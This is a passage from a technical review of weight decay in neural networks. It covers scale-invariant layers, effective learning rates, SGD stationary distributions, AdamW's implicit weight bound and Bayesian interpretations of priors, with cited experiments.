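They then trained a network without decay, but after each epoch they rescaled each normalized layer to the norm it had at the same epoch of a run with decay. Rescaling doesn't change the function, so it can only affect training by changing the size of later steps. It closed almost the entire accuracy gap between training with and without decay. Without decay or rescaling, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell by a factor of ten in the first 50 epochs. I think this is the best evidence that decay on normalized layers works through the step size, because the experiment changes the step size without adding a penalty.

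Van Laarhoven had found the same pattern in a smaller network with four convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of η and λ. For SGD, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, as we would expect if the product ηλ is what matters. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect unless it was very large.

The effective learning rate doesn't explain all of weight decay's effect. Zhang and colleagues closed the gap fully only when they also applied decay to the last layer. Normalization doesn't follow this layer, so the size of its weights still affects the function, and decay acts there as an ordinary Gaussian prior. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its output weights by a number greater than 1 makes it more confident and lowers the log-loss, so without a penalty nothing in the loss would stop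 these weights from growing. The scale-invariant weights can shrink toward zero without changing the function, so the penalized loss can approach the loss plus the penalty on the remaining parameters.

The effect of weight decay on the gains and shifts inside normalization layers is less clear. Van Laarhoven argues that in a ReLU network the next normalization layer cancels any change in the scale of the signal, so a penalty effectively constrains only the gains of the last layer. In his preliminary experiments, penalizing gains and shifts made no difference.

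In *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) froze every parameter that was not scale-invariant and found that runs with the same product ηλ ended up behaving similarly, whatever the ratio of η to λ. But when all parameters were trainable, λ also mattered separately from the product, and the networks reached a low test error only for particular values of λ.

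### Does training forget its starting point?

The norm eventually stops depending on its initial value, and the function may too. Li, Lyu and Arora conjecture that after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), the distribution of the network's outputs on any input no longer depends on the distribution of the initial weights. They call this the fast equilibrium conjecture because the usual theoretical bounds on the time such random processes take to reach equilibrium grow exponentially with 1/η. The conjecture excludes pathological initializations, such as those where every unit is stuck at zero.

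They tested it by training a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 500 times under each of three schedules. One schedule kept η and λ at 0.1. The other two started with either η or λ four times as large and halved it after epochs 40 and 80, so ηλ was the same in all three from epoch 81. From then on, their average training and test errors were almost identical. The errors still matched after epoch 121, when all the runs switched to η = 0.01 without decay.

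Five runs of a residual network on CIFAR-10 each followed a different random schedule for 500 epochs, then switched to common settings. All five reached about 95% test accuracy after a final reduction in the learning rate.

The weights depend on their initialization for longer. Averaging the weights from two epochs of the same run raised test accuracy by about 2 points, but earlier studies found no such improvement from averaging the weights of runs with different initializations. Each run therefore seems to stay in its own part of weight space, even when the distribution of functions across runs is the same.

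If the conjecture is right, the initialization distribution cannot be the prior for a normalized network that trains long enough at constant settings, because different initializations lead to the same distribution over functions. This distribution isn't an ordinary posterior, since it depends on the learning rate. However, most runs do not stay at constant settings long enough for the argument to apply to the final network. If η drops from 0.1 to 0.001 near the end, with λ = 0.0005, the norm takes 500,000 steps to adjust instead of 5,000, or nearly 1,300 epochs of CIFAR-10. Li, Lyu and Arora note that practitioners usually stop soon after the last learning rate reduction, well before the network reaches a new equilibrium.

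Li, Wang and Yu later proved a version of the conjecture. They assume that the minima of the loss form one connected surface, that gradient noise can push the weights in every direction along it, and that training starts close enough to reach it. In the limit of small ηλ, SGD first reaches the surface and then drifts along it until the distribution of directions no longer depends on the starting point. They call this a partial proof. The theorem also requires η to stay below some constant multiple of λ in the limit, but in the examples above η is 200 times λ. It doesn't give the time the drift takes in a real network.

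A network can take much longer to reach equilibrium than its norm takes to settle. When Li, Wang and Yu trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.8 and λ = 0.0005, its norm, training accuracy and test accuracy all levelled off within 100 epochs. They then continued training from different epochs with the learning rate lowered to 0.001. The longer a network had trained at the high rate, the better the test accuracy it then reached, and this held well past the first 100 epochs at that rate. This counts against Li, Lyu and Arora's suggestion that a stable norm is a good sign of equilibrium.

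### When the balance fails

The balance calculation assumes that G stays roughly constant, but G can become very small when a network fits its training set almost perfectly. Decay then shrinks the weights while the gradient updates do little to grow them, so the effective learning rate rises. Eventually SGD takes a few very large steps and leaves the low-loss region. The gradients become large again, the weights grow, the effective learning rate falls, and the network starts to converge again.

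Lobacheva and colleagues saw this cycle repeat over 1,000 epochs. In a scale-invariant convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.001, it occurred for learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3, and higher rates gave shorter cycles. When they fixed the norm of the weights, the cycles disappeared. They therefore replace the single equilibrium with a range. If G stays between ℓ and L, the squared norm ends up between ℓ√(η/(2λ)) and L√(η/(2λ)).

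Training also reaches different functions in different cycles. On CIFAR-10, combining the predictions of networks from cycles far enough apart reduced the test error as much as combining two independently trained networks. The cycles rarely appear in ordinary training because it uses fewer epochs and lowers the learning rate over time. Data augmentation also delays them by making the training set harder to fit.

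Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derive an exact rule for each step of SGD. Let Φ be the effective learning rate divided by 1 − ηλ. If η and λ are constant, then

Φ_new = BΦ/(1 + Φ²G²), where B = 1/(1 − ηλ)².

Since B is greater than 1, weight decay increases Φ, while the gradient decreases it. The two effects cancel when ΦG = √(B − 1) ≈ √(2ηλ), which is the same rotation per step as before.

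They then solve a simple regression model without gradient noise and show that this balance point is unstable. Small deviations spiral outwards, growing by a factor of √(1 + a − a²) at each step, where a = 1 − ηλ. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the factor is about 1.000025, so a deviation takes about 40,000 steps to grow by a factor of e. The model may therefore be compatible with runs that look settled for a long time.

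The rule held to within rounding error in image classifiers and GPT-2-style language models trained with SGD, as expected of an algebraic identity. Another experiment adjusted the learning rate at every step to keep B at a chosen value. (When η changes, B also includes the ratio of the new learning rate to the old one.) Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest at B = 1 and dropped by more than 20 points when B differed from 1 by 2%. Amin and colleagues conclude that B controls training. But a 2% difference has a large effect on the learning rate because it compounds at every step. At B = 0.98, the learning rate after 1,000 steps is less than two billionths of its initial value.

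Fixing the weight norm removes the feedback between decay and step size, so the effective learning rate can be studied by itself. Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues did this in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, training a convolutional network and a residual network at effective rates from 10⁻⁷ to 5. At low rates the loss converged towards a minimum. At medium rates it fluctuated around a level well above the minimum but below that of random guessing, and at high rates training diverged.

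A sum of three copies of the toy loss x²/(x² + y²), multiplied by 1, 2 and 4, behaves the same way. Each copy can converge only if its own effective rate is below the inverse of its multiplier. Since the copies share one fixed total norm, they can all converge only if the overall rate is below 1/(1 + 2 + 4) = 1/7.

Kodryan and colleagues trained real networks from the same initial weights, with the same sequence of batches, at different effective learning rates. Among the rates at which the networks converged, different rates led to different minima, and higher rates led to flatter minima with lower test error. However, these runs had no weight decay, and the norm never changed.

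## The posterior over weight directions

The penalized loss of a normalized network has no minimum, but the posterior is still a proper distribution. Only the direction of scale-invariant weights affects the output, so we can integrate out their length. A Gaussian prior on the weights then implies the same prior distribution over directions, whatever its variance.

### Integrating out the length

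Suppose first that the network has d weights and its output depends only on their overall direction. Write w = ru, where r is the length of w and u is a point on the unit sphere. Volume again grows as r^(d−1), so the prior probability of a small range of lengths and directions is proportional to

r^(d−1) exp(−r²/(2s²)) dr du.

The density doesn't depend on u. Integrating over r gives a number that depends on s and d but is the same for every direction, so the prior over directions is uniform.

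The likelihood is also the same at every length, because L(ru) = L(u). It therefore comes out of the integral:

p(u | D) ∝ exp(−nL(u)) ∫ r^(d−1) exp(−r²/(2s²)) dr ∝ exp(−nL(u)).

The posterior over directions does not depend on the prior variance, and so does not depend on λ. The length of the weight vector keeps its prior distribution whatever the data, but it has no effect on predictions. Bayesian predictions with λ = 0.0005 and λ = 0.05 are therefore identical. The posterior over directions can also have a mode, which the posterior over weights lacked. This mode is the direction with the lowest training loss, so MAP estimation on the sphere is the same as maximizing the likelihood.

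The toy loss x²/(x² + y²) is lowest along the y-axis. The prior puts a third of its probability within 30 degrees of that axis. With n = 10, the posterior puts 97% there, whether the prior variance is 0.01 or 100.

Most networks have many separately normalized groups of weights, such as the input weights of each unit under batch normalization. The same calculation gives each group its own uniform distribution over directions, even if the groups have different prior variances. In the earlier example, the Gaussian prior implied by weight decay had more than 11 times the variance of He initialization. That difference is irrelevant in a normalized layer, because both distributions make the directions uniform. As priors over functions, they can differ only in the parameters whose size affects the function.

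### Priors that favour some directions

The calculation works for any prior whose density depends only on the length of w. A multivariate Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, also gives uniform directions. So does a prior that fixes the length at 1 and draws the direction uniformly.

Priors without this symmetry can still favour some functions over others. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the density of a direction u is proportional to (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)^(−d/2). If there are two weights, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the density along the first axis is 4 times the density along the second. Doubling both standard deviations leaves this ratio at 4.

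Drawing every weight independently from a Laplace distribution gives a density over directions proportional to (|u₁| + … + |u_d|)^(−d). With ten weights, the density is 100,000 times higher where only one weight is nonzero than where all ten have the same size. The scale of the Laplace distribution cancels here too, so we have to change the prior's shape to give a normalized layer an informative prior.

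### Parameters and batches that complicate the result

Real networks also have parameters whose size matters, such as the weights of an unnormalized output layer. If v stands for all of these, the joint posterior is

p(u, v | D) ∝ exp(−nL(u, v)) p(v).

Weight decay on v still corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nλ). It can also affect the directions indirectly, because the size of the output weights changes how strongly the likelihood favors some directions over others. The posterior over u is therefore independent of λ only when the whole network is scale-invariant.

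Batch normalization causes a different problem, because the output for one example also depends on the rest of the batch. If a unit's weighted sums for three examples are 1, 2 and 3, the normalized value of the middle example is 0. If the 3 becomes a 6, that value falls to about −0.46, even though the weights and the middle example are the same. An ordinary likelihood is a product of one factor per example, each depending only on the weights and that example, and batch normalization rules out such a factorization. We could compute the means and standard deviations over the whole training set and still use exp(−nL(u)), but then adding an example would change the contributions of all the others. Layer normalization and weight normalization don't have this problem, because they don't mix examples.

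Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, use the dependence on the batch as a source of uncertainty. They treat the batch means and standard deviations as the random quantities, and interpret training as fitting an approximate posterior over them. To match weight decay to a prior, they have to assume that

- batch normalization follows every layer, without gains or shifts,
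- the units within a layer are uncorrelated, and
- both the data set and the batches are large.

The resulting prior is over batch statistics, not weights. It is nearly flat for the means and concentrated near zero for the standard deviations.

To make a prediction, Teye and colleagues run the network several times with different random batches from the training set and average the outputs. The spread of the outputs gave better uncertainty estimates than a constant error bar on nearly all their data sets. But this spread depends on the batch size, since larger batches have more stable means, whereas the spread of a posterior depends on the total amount of data.

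### The distribution that SGD settles into

We can now compare the posterior exp(−nL(u)) with what SGD does on the same sphere. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) derive the distribution of directions after SGD has run for a long time at constant settings. They approximate its steps by a continuous random process and assume isotropic gradient noise, meaning that for weights of length 1, the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction along the sphere and at every point on it.

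Suppose for now that the length r is fixed, so the effective learning rate ε = η/r² is constant. In each step the gradient moves the direction downhill by ε∇L, and the noise scatters it with variance ε²σ². If ρ is the density of directions, the two effects cancel when

ερ∇L + (ε²σ²/2)∇ρ = 0.

The solution is the Gibbs distribution ρ ∝ exp(−L/T), with temperature T = εσ²/2. The Bayesian posterior over directions has the same form, with T = 1/n.

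With weight decay, the length settles where shrinkage balances growth. The noise has total variance σ²(d−1), because the sphere has d−1 independent directions at each point. Using this in place of G² in the earlier balance gives

r⁴ = ησ²(d−1)/(2λ).

Substituting this length into T = ησ²/(2r²) gives

T = √(ηλσ²/(2(d−1))).

Quadrupling λ divides r⁴ by 4 and r² by 2. The effective learning rate η/r² then doubles, and so does T. Quadrupling η also doubles T, because r² only doubles while η increases fourfold.

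In the toy example, SGD at T = 0.1 would have the same distribution as the posterior for n = 10, with 97% of the probability within 30 degrees of the best axis. If we quadruple λ, T rises to 0.2 and SGD's share falls to 86%, while the posterior's stays at 97%.

Under these assumptions, the weight decay λ affects the temperature T but leaves the prior over directions uniform. Two directions u and v have relative density exp(−[L(u) − L(v)]/T), so changing λ changes how much a difference in loss affects their relative density. If they fit the data equally well, their densities are equal for every λ. Doubling the number of examples while keeping the same settings and noise halves the Bayesian temperature but does not change T.

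A temperature can still affect which kind of solution training finds, because regions differ in volume as well as in loss. Suppose two bowl-shaped regions have minimum losses that differ by 0.01. The one with the lower minimum is narrower, with a thousandth of the other's volume at any given height above the minimum. The narrow region is about 22 times as probable as the wide one at T = 0.001, but the wide region is about 7 times as probable at T = 0.002. Stronger weight decay can therefore favour flatter solutions even if the prior does not prefer them.

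### How the predictions fared on real networks

In a simulation with three weights and artificial isotropic noise, the average loss and the spread of directions both matched the theory. In real networks, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. For this case, Sadrtdinov and colleagues follow an earlier result by Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto, which replaces the loss in the exponent with an unknown function Φ(u). Φ depends on both the loss and the structure of the noise, and equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic. Two directions with the same loss can therefore have different probabilities, so the Gibbs distribution need not resemble a Bayesian posterior at any temperature.

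Nobody knows Φ for these networks, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues could directly test only two predictions, one about the length of the weights and one about their entropy, which measures how widely the weights are spread. They trained a fully scale-invariant residual network on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of η and λ. They made it narrow, with only 43,692 weights, partly so that it would not fit the training set perfectly.

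The length closely followed the formula except at large η and λ, where the continuous approximation fails because it leaves out the extra length that each discrete step along the average gradient adds. But σ² varied, mainly with the product ηλ, so quadrupling λ doubles T only to the extent that σ² stays the same. At λ = 0.1, raising η from 0.1 to about 0.3 even lowered T.

The entropy prediction says that the rate at which entropy rises with log η, minus the rate at which it rises with log λ, equals (d−1)/2. After smoothing their noisy entropy estimates, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found these maximum errors:

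| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Convolutional network | 17.6% | 23.3% |

The largest errors for the convolutional network were near the edges of the tested range, and its average errors were 6.1% and 12.3%.

This agreement is only weak evidence that the distribution of directions has the Gibbs form, because any distribution that depends on η and λ only through their product would produce the same agreement. The entropy of the weights is the entropy of their directions plus (d−1) log r. For any such distribution, the entropy of the directions contributes equally to both rates and cancels, so the (d−1)/2 comes from the length formula alone.

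They also tried a more ordinary residual network with data augmentation, in which 1,600 of the 176,152 parameters were not scale-invariant. The entropy relation held to within 8.6%, but the formula consistently underestimated the length. The noise variance depended on η and λ separately, not just on their product.

The most important exception is networks large enough to fit every training example. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a wider residual network at fixed effective learning rates, its loss levelled off only at the three highest rates. At lower rates the loss and the gradient noise kept falling, as in the converging runs of Kodryan and colleagues. This corresponds to T approaching 0, where the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the directions with the lowest loss. But SGD reaches only one of these directions, and once the noise has vanished it can't move to the others. Which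 one it reaches can therefore depend on where training started and how it proceeded.

### Error bars that depend on an irrelevant length

The length of normalized weights also causes problems for approximate Bayesian methods that use ordinary weight coordinates. The linearised Laplace method replaces a trained network with a first-order approximation around the trained weights, which is linear in the weights. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior is approximately Gaussian, and the spread of the linear model's outputs under this posterior gives error bars for the network's predictions. These error bars are sensitive to the width of the prior, which can be chosen by maximizing the evidence, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior.

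Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, show that normalization layers can make the error bars arbitrary. Multiplying the normalized weights by k leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the gradients of the outputs by k. Consider a single direction in weight space. Let the output have gradient a along it when k = 1, let h be the curvature that the data contribute, and let γ be the prior precision, the inverse of the prior variance. The variance of the prediction is

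(a/k)² / (h/k² + γ) = a²/(h + γk²).

If a, h and γ all equal 1, the variance is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.1 for k = 3, although the two networks compute the same function.

If these weights had their own γ, maximizing the evidence would make it proportional to 1/k², and k would cancel. A single γ for the whole network can't adjust like this, because it also applies to weights that are not normalized. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate regularizer for each normalized group and another for the remaining parameters. They prove that the error bars then no longer depend on k, provided we also recompute the best weights for the linear model. We can't use the trained weights instead, because they can't be a minimum of the penalized loss.

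Even with this fix, the method differs from the exact posterior over directions. The linear model isn't scale-invariant, so each group's prior precision still affects its error bars and has to be fitted to the data, whereas the exact posterior has no such setting. The approximation is nevertheless practical at scale. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) resolved the conflict between linearised Laplace and normalization layers, and applied the method to an image network with 25 million weights, trained on 1.2 million images.

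### Approximate posteriors on the sphere

Another option is to approximate the posterior over directions itself. A common choice is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, whose density at a unit vector u is proportional to exp(κ μ·u). Here μ is the mean direction and κ is the concentration. The distribution is uniform when κ = 0.

*Radial and Directional Posteriors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses this distribution as both prior and posterior for the direction of each unit's input weights, and models their length separately with a distribution that encourages sparsity. The prior favours some directions over others unless its κ is 0. The length's distribution can affect predictions only where normalization doesn't cancel the length.

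*Geometric-Aware Variational Inference* (Brito, 2025) models only the direction, with a uniform prior on the sphere. Training balances the fit to the data against the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the approximate posterior is from the prior. Because the prior is uniform, this divergence depends on the concentration κ and the number of inputs D, but not on the mean direction μ, so it penalizes certainty about the direction without favoring any particular direction.

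In practice, Brito replaces the random directions with noise added to each unit's weighted sum. If the noise has standard deviation τ, the penalty is approximately

((D−1)/2) log(1 + D/((D−1)τ²)).

For a unit with 100 inputs, reducing τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the penalty from about 35 to 229. Each layer learns its own noise level, and there is no prior variance to choose. On CIFAR-10 the method reduced the calibration error to less than a fifth of the baseline's.

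The approximation is still crude. A von Mises-Fisher distribution has one peak and spreads equally in all directions perpendicular to its mean. The exact posterior can have many peaks, and around each one it is narrow where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is nearly flat.

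## Decoupled weight decay in Adam and in language-model training

Language models are usually trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, so training no longer minimizes the loss plus a squared penalty. Researchers have interpreted this decay in several other ways. Only one of these, a limit on the size of each weight, corresponds exactly to a prior over fixed weights, and at ordinary settings the limit has almost no effect.

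### Two ways to add decay to Adam

Adam adapts each weight's step to the typical size of that weight's gradient. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. At each step the old averages keep a fraction β₁ or β₂ of their value, by default 0.9 and 0.999. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, compare two ways of adding decay. Leaving out small numerical corrections, they are:

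| | Adam with a squared penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient used in m and v | ∇L(w) + λw | ∇L(w) |
| Update | w ← w − η m/√v | w ← w − η m/√v − ηλw |

With the penalty, Adam divides λw by √v, along with the gradient of the loss. Suppose two weights have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and the penalty adds little to v. The penalty then shrinks the first weight by a fraction ηλ per step and the second by 100ηλ, whereas AdamW shrinks both by ηλ. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no penalty coefficient makes the two methods equivalent when an optimizer scales different weights differently. In their image-classification experiments, AdamW reduced test error by 15% relative to Adam with the penalty.

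### Why AdamW has no fixed log-prior

If √v stayed at a constant value sᵢ for each weight, we could write AdamW's update as

wᵢ ← wᵢ − (η/sᵢ)(∂L/∂wᵢ + λsᵢwᵢ).

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the gradient of L + (λ/2) Σ sᵢwᵢ². Decay would then correspond to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nλsᵢ) for weight i. But √v changes at every step and depends on the data and the path of training, so it can't set the variance of a prior chosen in advance.

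Multiplying the loss by 10 shows the same problem. It multiplies both m and √v by 10, so AdamW takes the same steps. In Bayes' rule, it multiplies the log-likelihood by 10, as if we had observed every example ten times, and the posterior mode moves away from the prior's peak. A smooth log-prior can't reproduce AdamW's insensitivity to the scale of the loss unless the prior has no effect on the solution. A hard constraint can, because the best point inside a fixed region stays the same when we multiply the loss.

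### A limit on the largest weight

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, show that AdamW does have such a constraint. They assume exact gradients, β₁ ≤ β₂, and a learning rate that never increases but whose sum over all steps is infinite. If AdamW converges, its limit is a stationary point of the problem

minimize L(w) subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every i.

A simpler optimizer shows why. If the gradient is constant, m/√v equals its sign, and the update becomes

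w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ × (−sign(∇L)/λ).

Each new weight is a weighted average of its old value and either 1/λ or −1/λ. A weight between −1/λ and 1/λ therefore stays in that range, and a weight outside it shrinks towards it.

For example, suppose the loss is ½(w − 0.8)² and λ = 1. A squared penalty moves the minimum to 0.4, but sign descent with decoupled weight decay and a slowly vanishing learning rate converges to 0.8. Near 0.8, about 90% of the sign steps go up and 10% go down, so their average cancels the decay. If the loss is ½(w − 3)² instead, the squared penalty gives 1.5 and the constraint |w| ≤ 1 gives 1.

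The constraint corresponds to a uniform prior on the box where every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. Inside the box, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so its mode is the point in the box with the lowest loss. At best, AdamW finds this mode. Unlike the Gaussian variance 1/(nλ), the size of the box does not depend on the number of examples.

In a scale-invariant layer the box excludes no function, because we can shrink any weight vector until it fits. The full posterior would still give more density to directions that point towards the box's corners, since the box extends further that way. With ten weights, directions in which all weights have the same size get 100,000 times the density of directions with one nonzero weight. Independent Laplace priors had exactly the opposite effect.

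Xie and Li tested the limit on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, using exact gradients for 12,800 passes through the Penn Treebank text. With λ set to 1 and 2, the largest weight stayed within the limits of 1 and ½ respectively when β₁ = β₂, or when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, but exceeded them with the default values of β₁ and β₂. They also doubt that weights reach the limit when gradients are very noisy, because noise makes √v large compared with m.

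At ordinary settings, weights are far below the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for large language models, which puts the limit at 10. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) estimates the typical size of a weight by treating training as a random walk. Each step adds about η² to a weight's mean square, while decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. The two cancel at a typical size of √(η/(2λ)), or about 0.055 for η = 0.0006. The limit is about 180 times larger, so the prior that corresponds to it hardly affects the solution.

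Xie and Li also prove a general theorem for optimizers that take the steepest step of length 1 under some norm. If training with weight decay converges, the final weights have a size of at most 1/λ under that norm. The theorem applies to an idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer that sets all the singular values of a weight matrix's update to about 1. A singular value is a factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. For idealized Muon, the theorem limits the weight matrix's largest singular value to 1/λ, which again corresponds to taking the posterior mode under a uniform prior. For large matrices, this limit is much tighter than AdamW's. With λ = 0.1, AdamW's box includes a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that stretches some vectors by a factor of 10,000, whereas idealized Muon allows a factor of at most 10. The version of Muon used in practice adds momentum and computes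 the singular values only approximately, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

### A prior on a moving target

Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, derives decay from a Gaussian prior, but one on a quantity that changes during training. Consider the best value w* of one weight, given the current values of all the others. As the others change, w* drifts. Aitchison models each step of this drift as

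w* ← (1 − η²/(2σ²)) w* + Gaussian noise of variance η².

Without data, w* settles into a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Each gradient is a noisy measurement of how far the current estimate is from w*. Bayesian filtering, a standard method for tracking moving quantities, alternates between predicting the drift and correcting the prediction with a measurement. The prediction step shrinks the estimate, and the correction step then adds the gradient multiplied by the remaining uncertainty, which approaches η/√v when the gradients carry enough information. Because the shrinkage happens before the correction, it isn't divided by √v, just as in AdamW.

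This does apply Bayes' rule, but the posterior differs from an ordinary posterior over fixed weights. Older gradients count for less because w* may have moved since, so the posterior doesn't narrow to a point even with unlimited data. The prior also depends on the learning rate. Setting the shrinkage equal to AdamW's ηλ gives a prior variance of σ² = η/(2λ), the same as in the random walk of Kosson and colleagues. In practice, Aitchison replaces the derived shrinkage with a free parameter, so the decay no longer has to match the prior variance.

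### An average of recent updates

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, rewrite the same update as

w_t = (1 − ηλ)w_{t−1} + ηλq_t, where q_t = −m/(λ√v).

The weights are therefore an exponential moving average of the q_t, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, this is about 16,700 steps. After 50,000 steps at these settings, the contribution of the initial weights has shrunk to 5% of its original size. The timescale determines how long old updates keep affecting the weights, but it does not define a probability distribution over weights or functions.

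Wang and Aitchison predicted that the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, would stay roughly constant as the data set grows. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT models on a quarter, half and all of OpenWebText, for about four passes each. The best λ fell as the data set grew, while the best timescale in passes changed much less.

They also trained GPTs with widths from 256 to 1,024, lowering the learning rate in proportion to 1/width. The best λ rose with width, and the best product ηλ stayed roughly constant. They ran each language-model setting once, but found similar patterns in image networks.

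I think the moving average explains the scaling better than a Gaussian prior does, although these results look like what we would expect from such a prior. If λ is proportional to width/n, the implied variance 1/(nλ) is proportional to 1/width and doesn't depend on n, much like the variance of a standard initialization. But a Gaussian prior gives no reason to change λ when only the learning rate η changes. Wang and Aitchison prove that in a scale-invariant network, AdamW gives the same outputs at every step if we halve η and the initial weights and double λ (and adjust a small numerical constant), even though this halves the implied Gaussian variance. They also cite experiments by Wortsman and colleagues in which the final loss depended less on η when ηλ was fixed than when λ was fixed.

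### Equal rotation across layers

AdamW, like SGD, can settle into a steady rate of rotation. In the random walk of Kosson and colleagues, it eventually turns each scale-invariant vector by about

√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

radians per step, whatever the size of its gradients. For η = 0.0006, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, this is about 0.14 degrees. With Adam and a squared penalty, the rotation depends on the gradients and can differ between layers. Kosson and colleagues measured a range of about 30 to 1 across the layers of an image network, which was about half a percentage point less accurate than with AdamW. Making the layers rotate at the same rate roughly closed this gap.

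They then removed decay from AdamW, fixed the length of each unit's weight vector and set the vector's average rotation directly. On OpenWebText, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 with both AdamW and controlled rotation, and 3.21 without decay. On a German–English translation task, controlled rotation initially lowered the score from 34.6 to 20.0. The original run had used too little decay to reach the predicted rotation, and after some tuning the score with controlled rotation was 34.7. These results suggest that decay helps by controlling how fast weights rotate, and equal rotation rates do not make some directions more probable than others in advance.

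### What decay changes in language models

Language-model training often uses each piece of text about once, so the model has little chance to memorize it. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) studied this case by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on OpenWebText with λ set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training ran for 50,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, usually 256 tokens (words or word fragments) long. The gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without decay, yet decay still lowered the final training loss. An ordinary penalty should not do this, because it sacrifices some fit to the data for smaller weights.

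The Gaussian correspondence gives an absurdly narrow prior here. The run processes about 3.3 billion tokens, so with λ = 0.1 the prior would have a standard deviation of about 0.00006, roughly 1,000 times smaller than the random-walk estimate of the typical weight, 0.055.

To test whether decay works through the step size, D'Angelo and colleagues trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate η so that η/‖w‖ matched its value in the runs with decay. For Adam-like optimizers, this ratio measures how far each step turns the weights. With numbers stored in 32-bit precision, the loss curves matched throughout training. The larger relative steps that decay produces help training move away from its starting point but also add noise. The runs with decay overtake the run without it only when the learning rate falls near the end and the noise subsides.

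A squared penalty added to the loss gave a similar improvement, so the decay did not need to be separate from the gradient in this experiment. Equal rotation may therefore matter less here than in the image network of Kosson and colleagues. D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test truly large models.

Matching the step size didn't reproduce every benefit of decay. The matched runs without decay diverged in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is standard for language models. In a separate test with sequences of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training, while runs with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 remained stable. Training without decay was stable in 32-bit precision. Decay was therefore preventing a numerical failure, which is unrelated to which functions are plausible.

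Decay can also affect stability when there are no rounding errors. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks by gradient descent with exact gradients in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* Without decay, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it. A squared penalty with λ = 0.02 should lower this level by only 0.02, from 100 to 99.98 for η = 0.02. In a fully connected network, however, the curvature settled at about 80, because shrinking the weights also moved the network towards regions of lower curvature. Training still oscillated there, so the lower curvature had not removed the instability. In convolutional networks, decay mainly damped the oscillations. The experiments did not include AdamW or language models, where gradient noise and the division by √v could change the result.

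## The initialization distribution read as a prior over functions

Weight decay is optional, but every training run starts from randomly drawn weights. The architecture turns their distribution into a prior over functions, which we can condition on the training data using Bayes' rule. On simple image tasks, the resulting posterior can closely match the functions that SGD finds. But the two don't match in other experiments, and rescaling the initial weights can change what SGD learns without changing the prior over functions.

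### The probability of a function

Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_w = f] p(w) dw.

Here p(w) is the initialization distribution, and 1[f_w = f] equals 1 if the weights w compute f and 0 otherwise. To get a posterior, we draw weights many times and discard every draw that makes a mistake on the training set S. For any function that fits S, its share of the remaining draws is

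P_B(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit S. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for anything else.

We can calculate P(f) exactly for a small network that computes Boolean functions. Take two inputs, each either −1 or +1, and three hidden units. Each hidden unit adds a bias to its weighted inputs and outputs the sign of the total. The output unit, which has no bias, takes the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden units. Two inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 16 possible functions. If all the weights and biases are independent standard Gaussians, the probabilities are:

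| Function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or one input copied or negated | 6 | 10.2% |
| AND, OR and their variants with negations | 8 | 4.7% |
| XOR (exactly one input is +1) and its negation | 2 | 0.33% |

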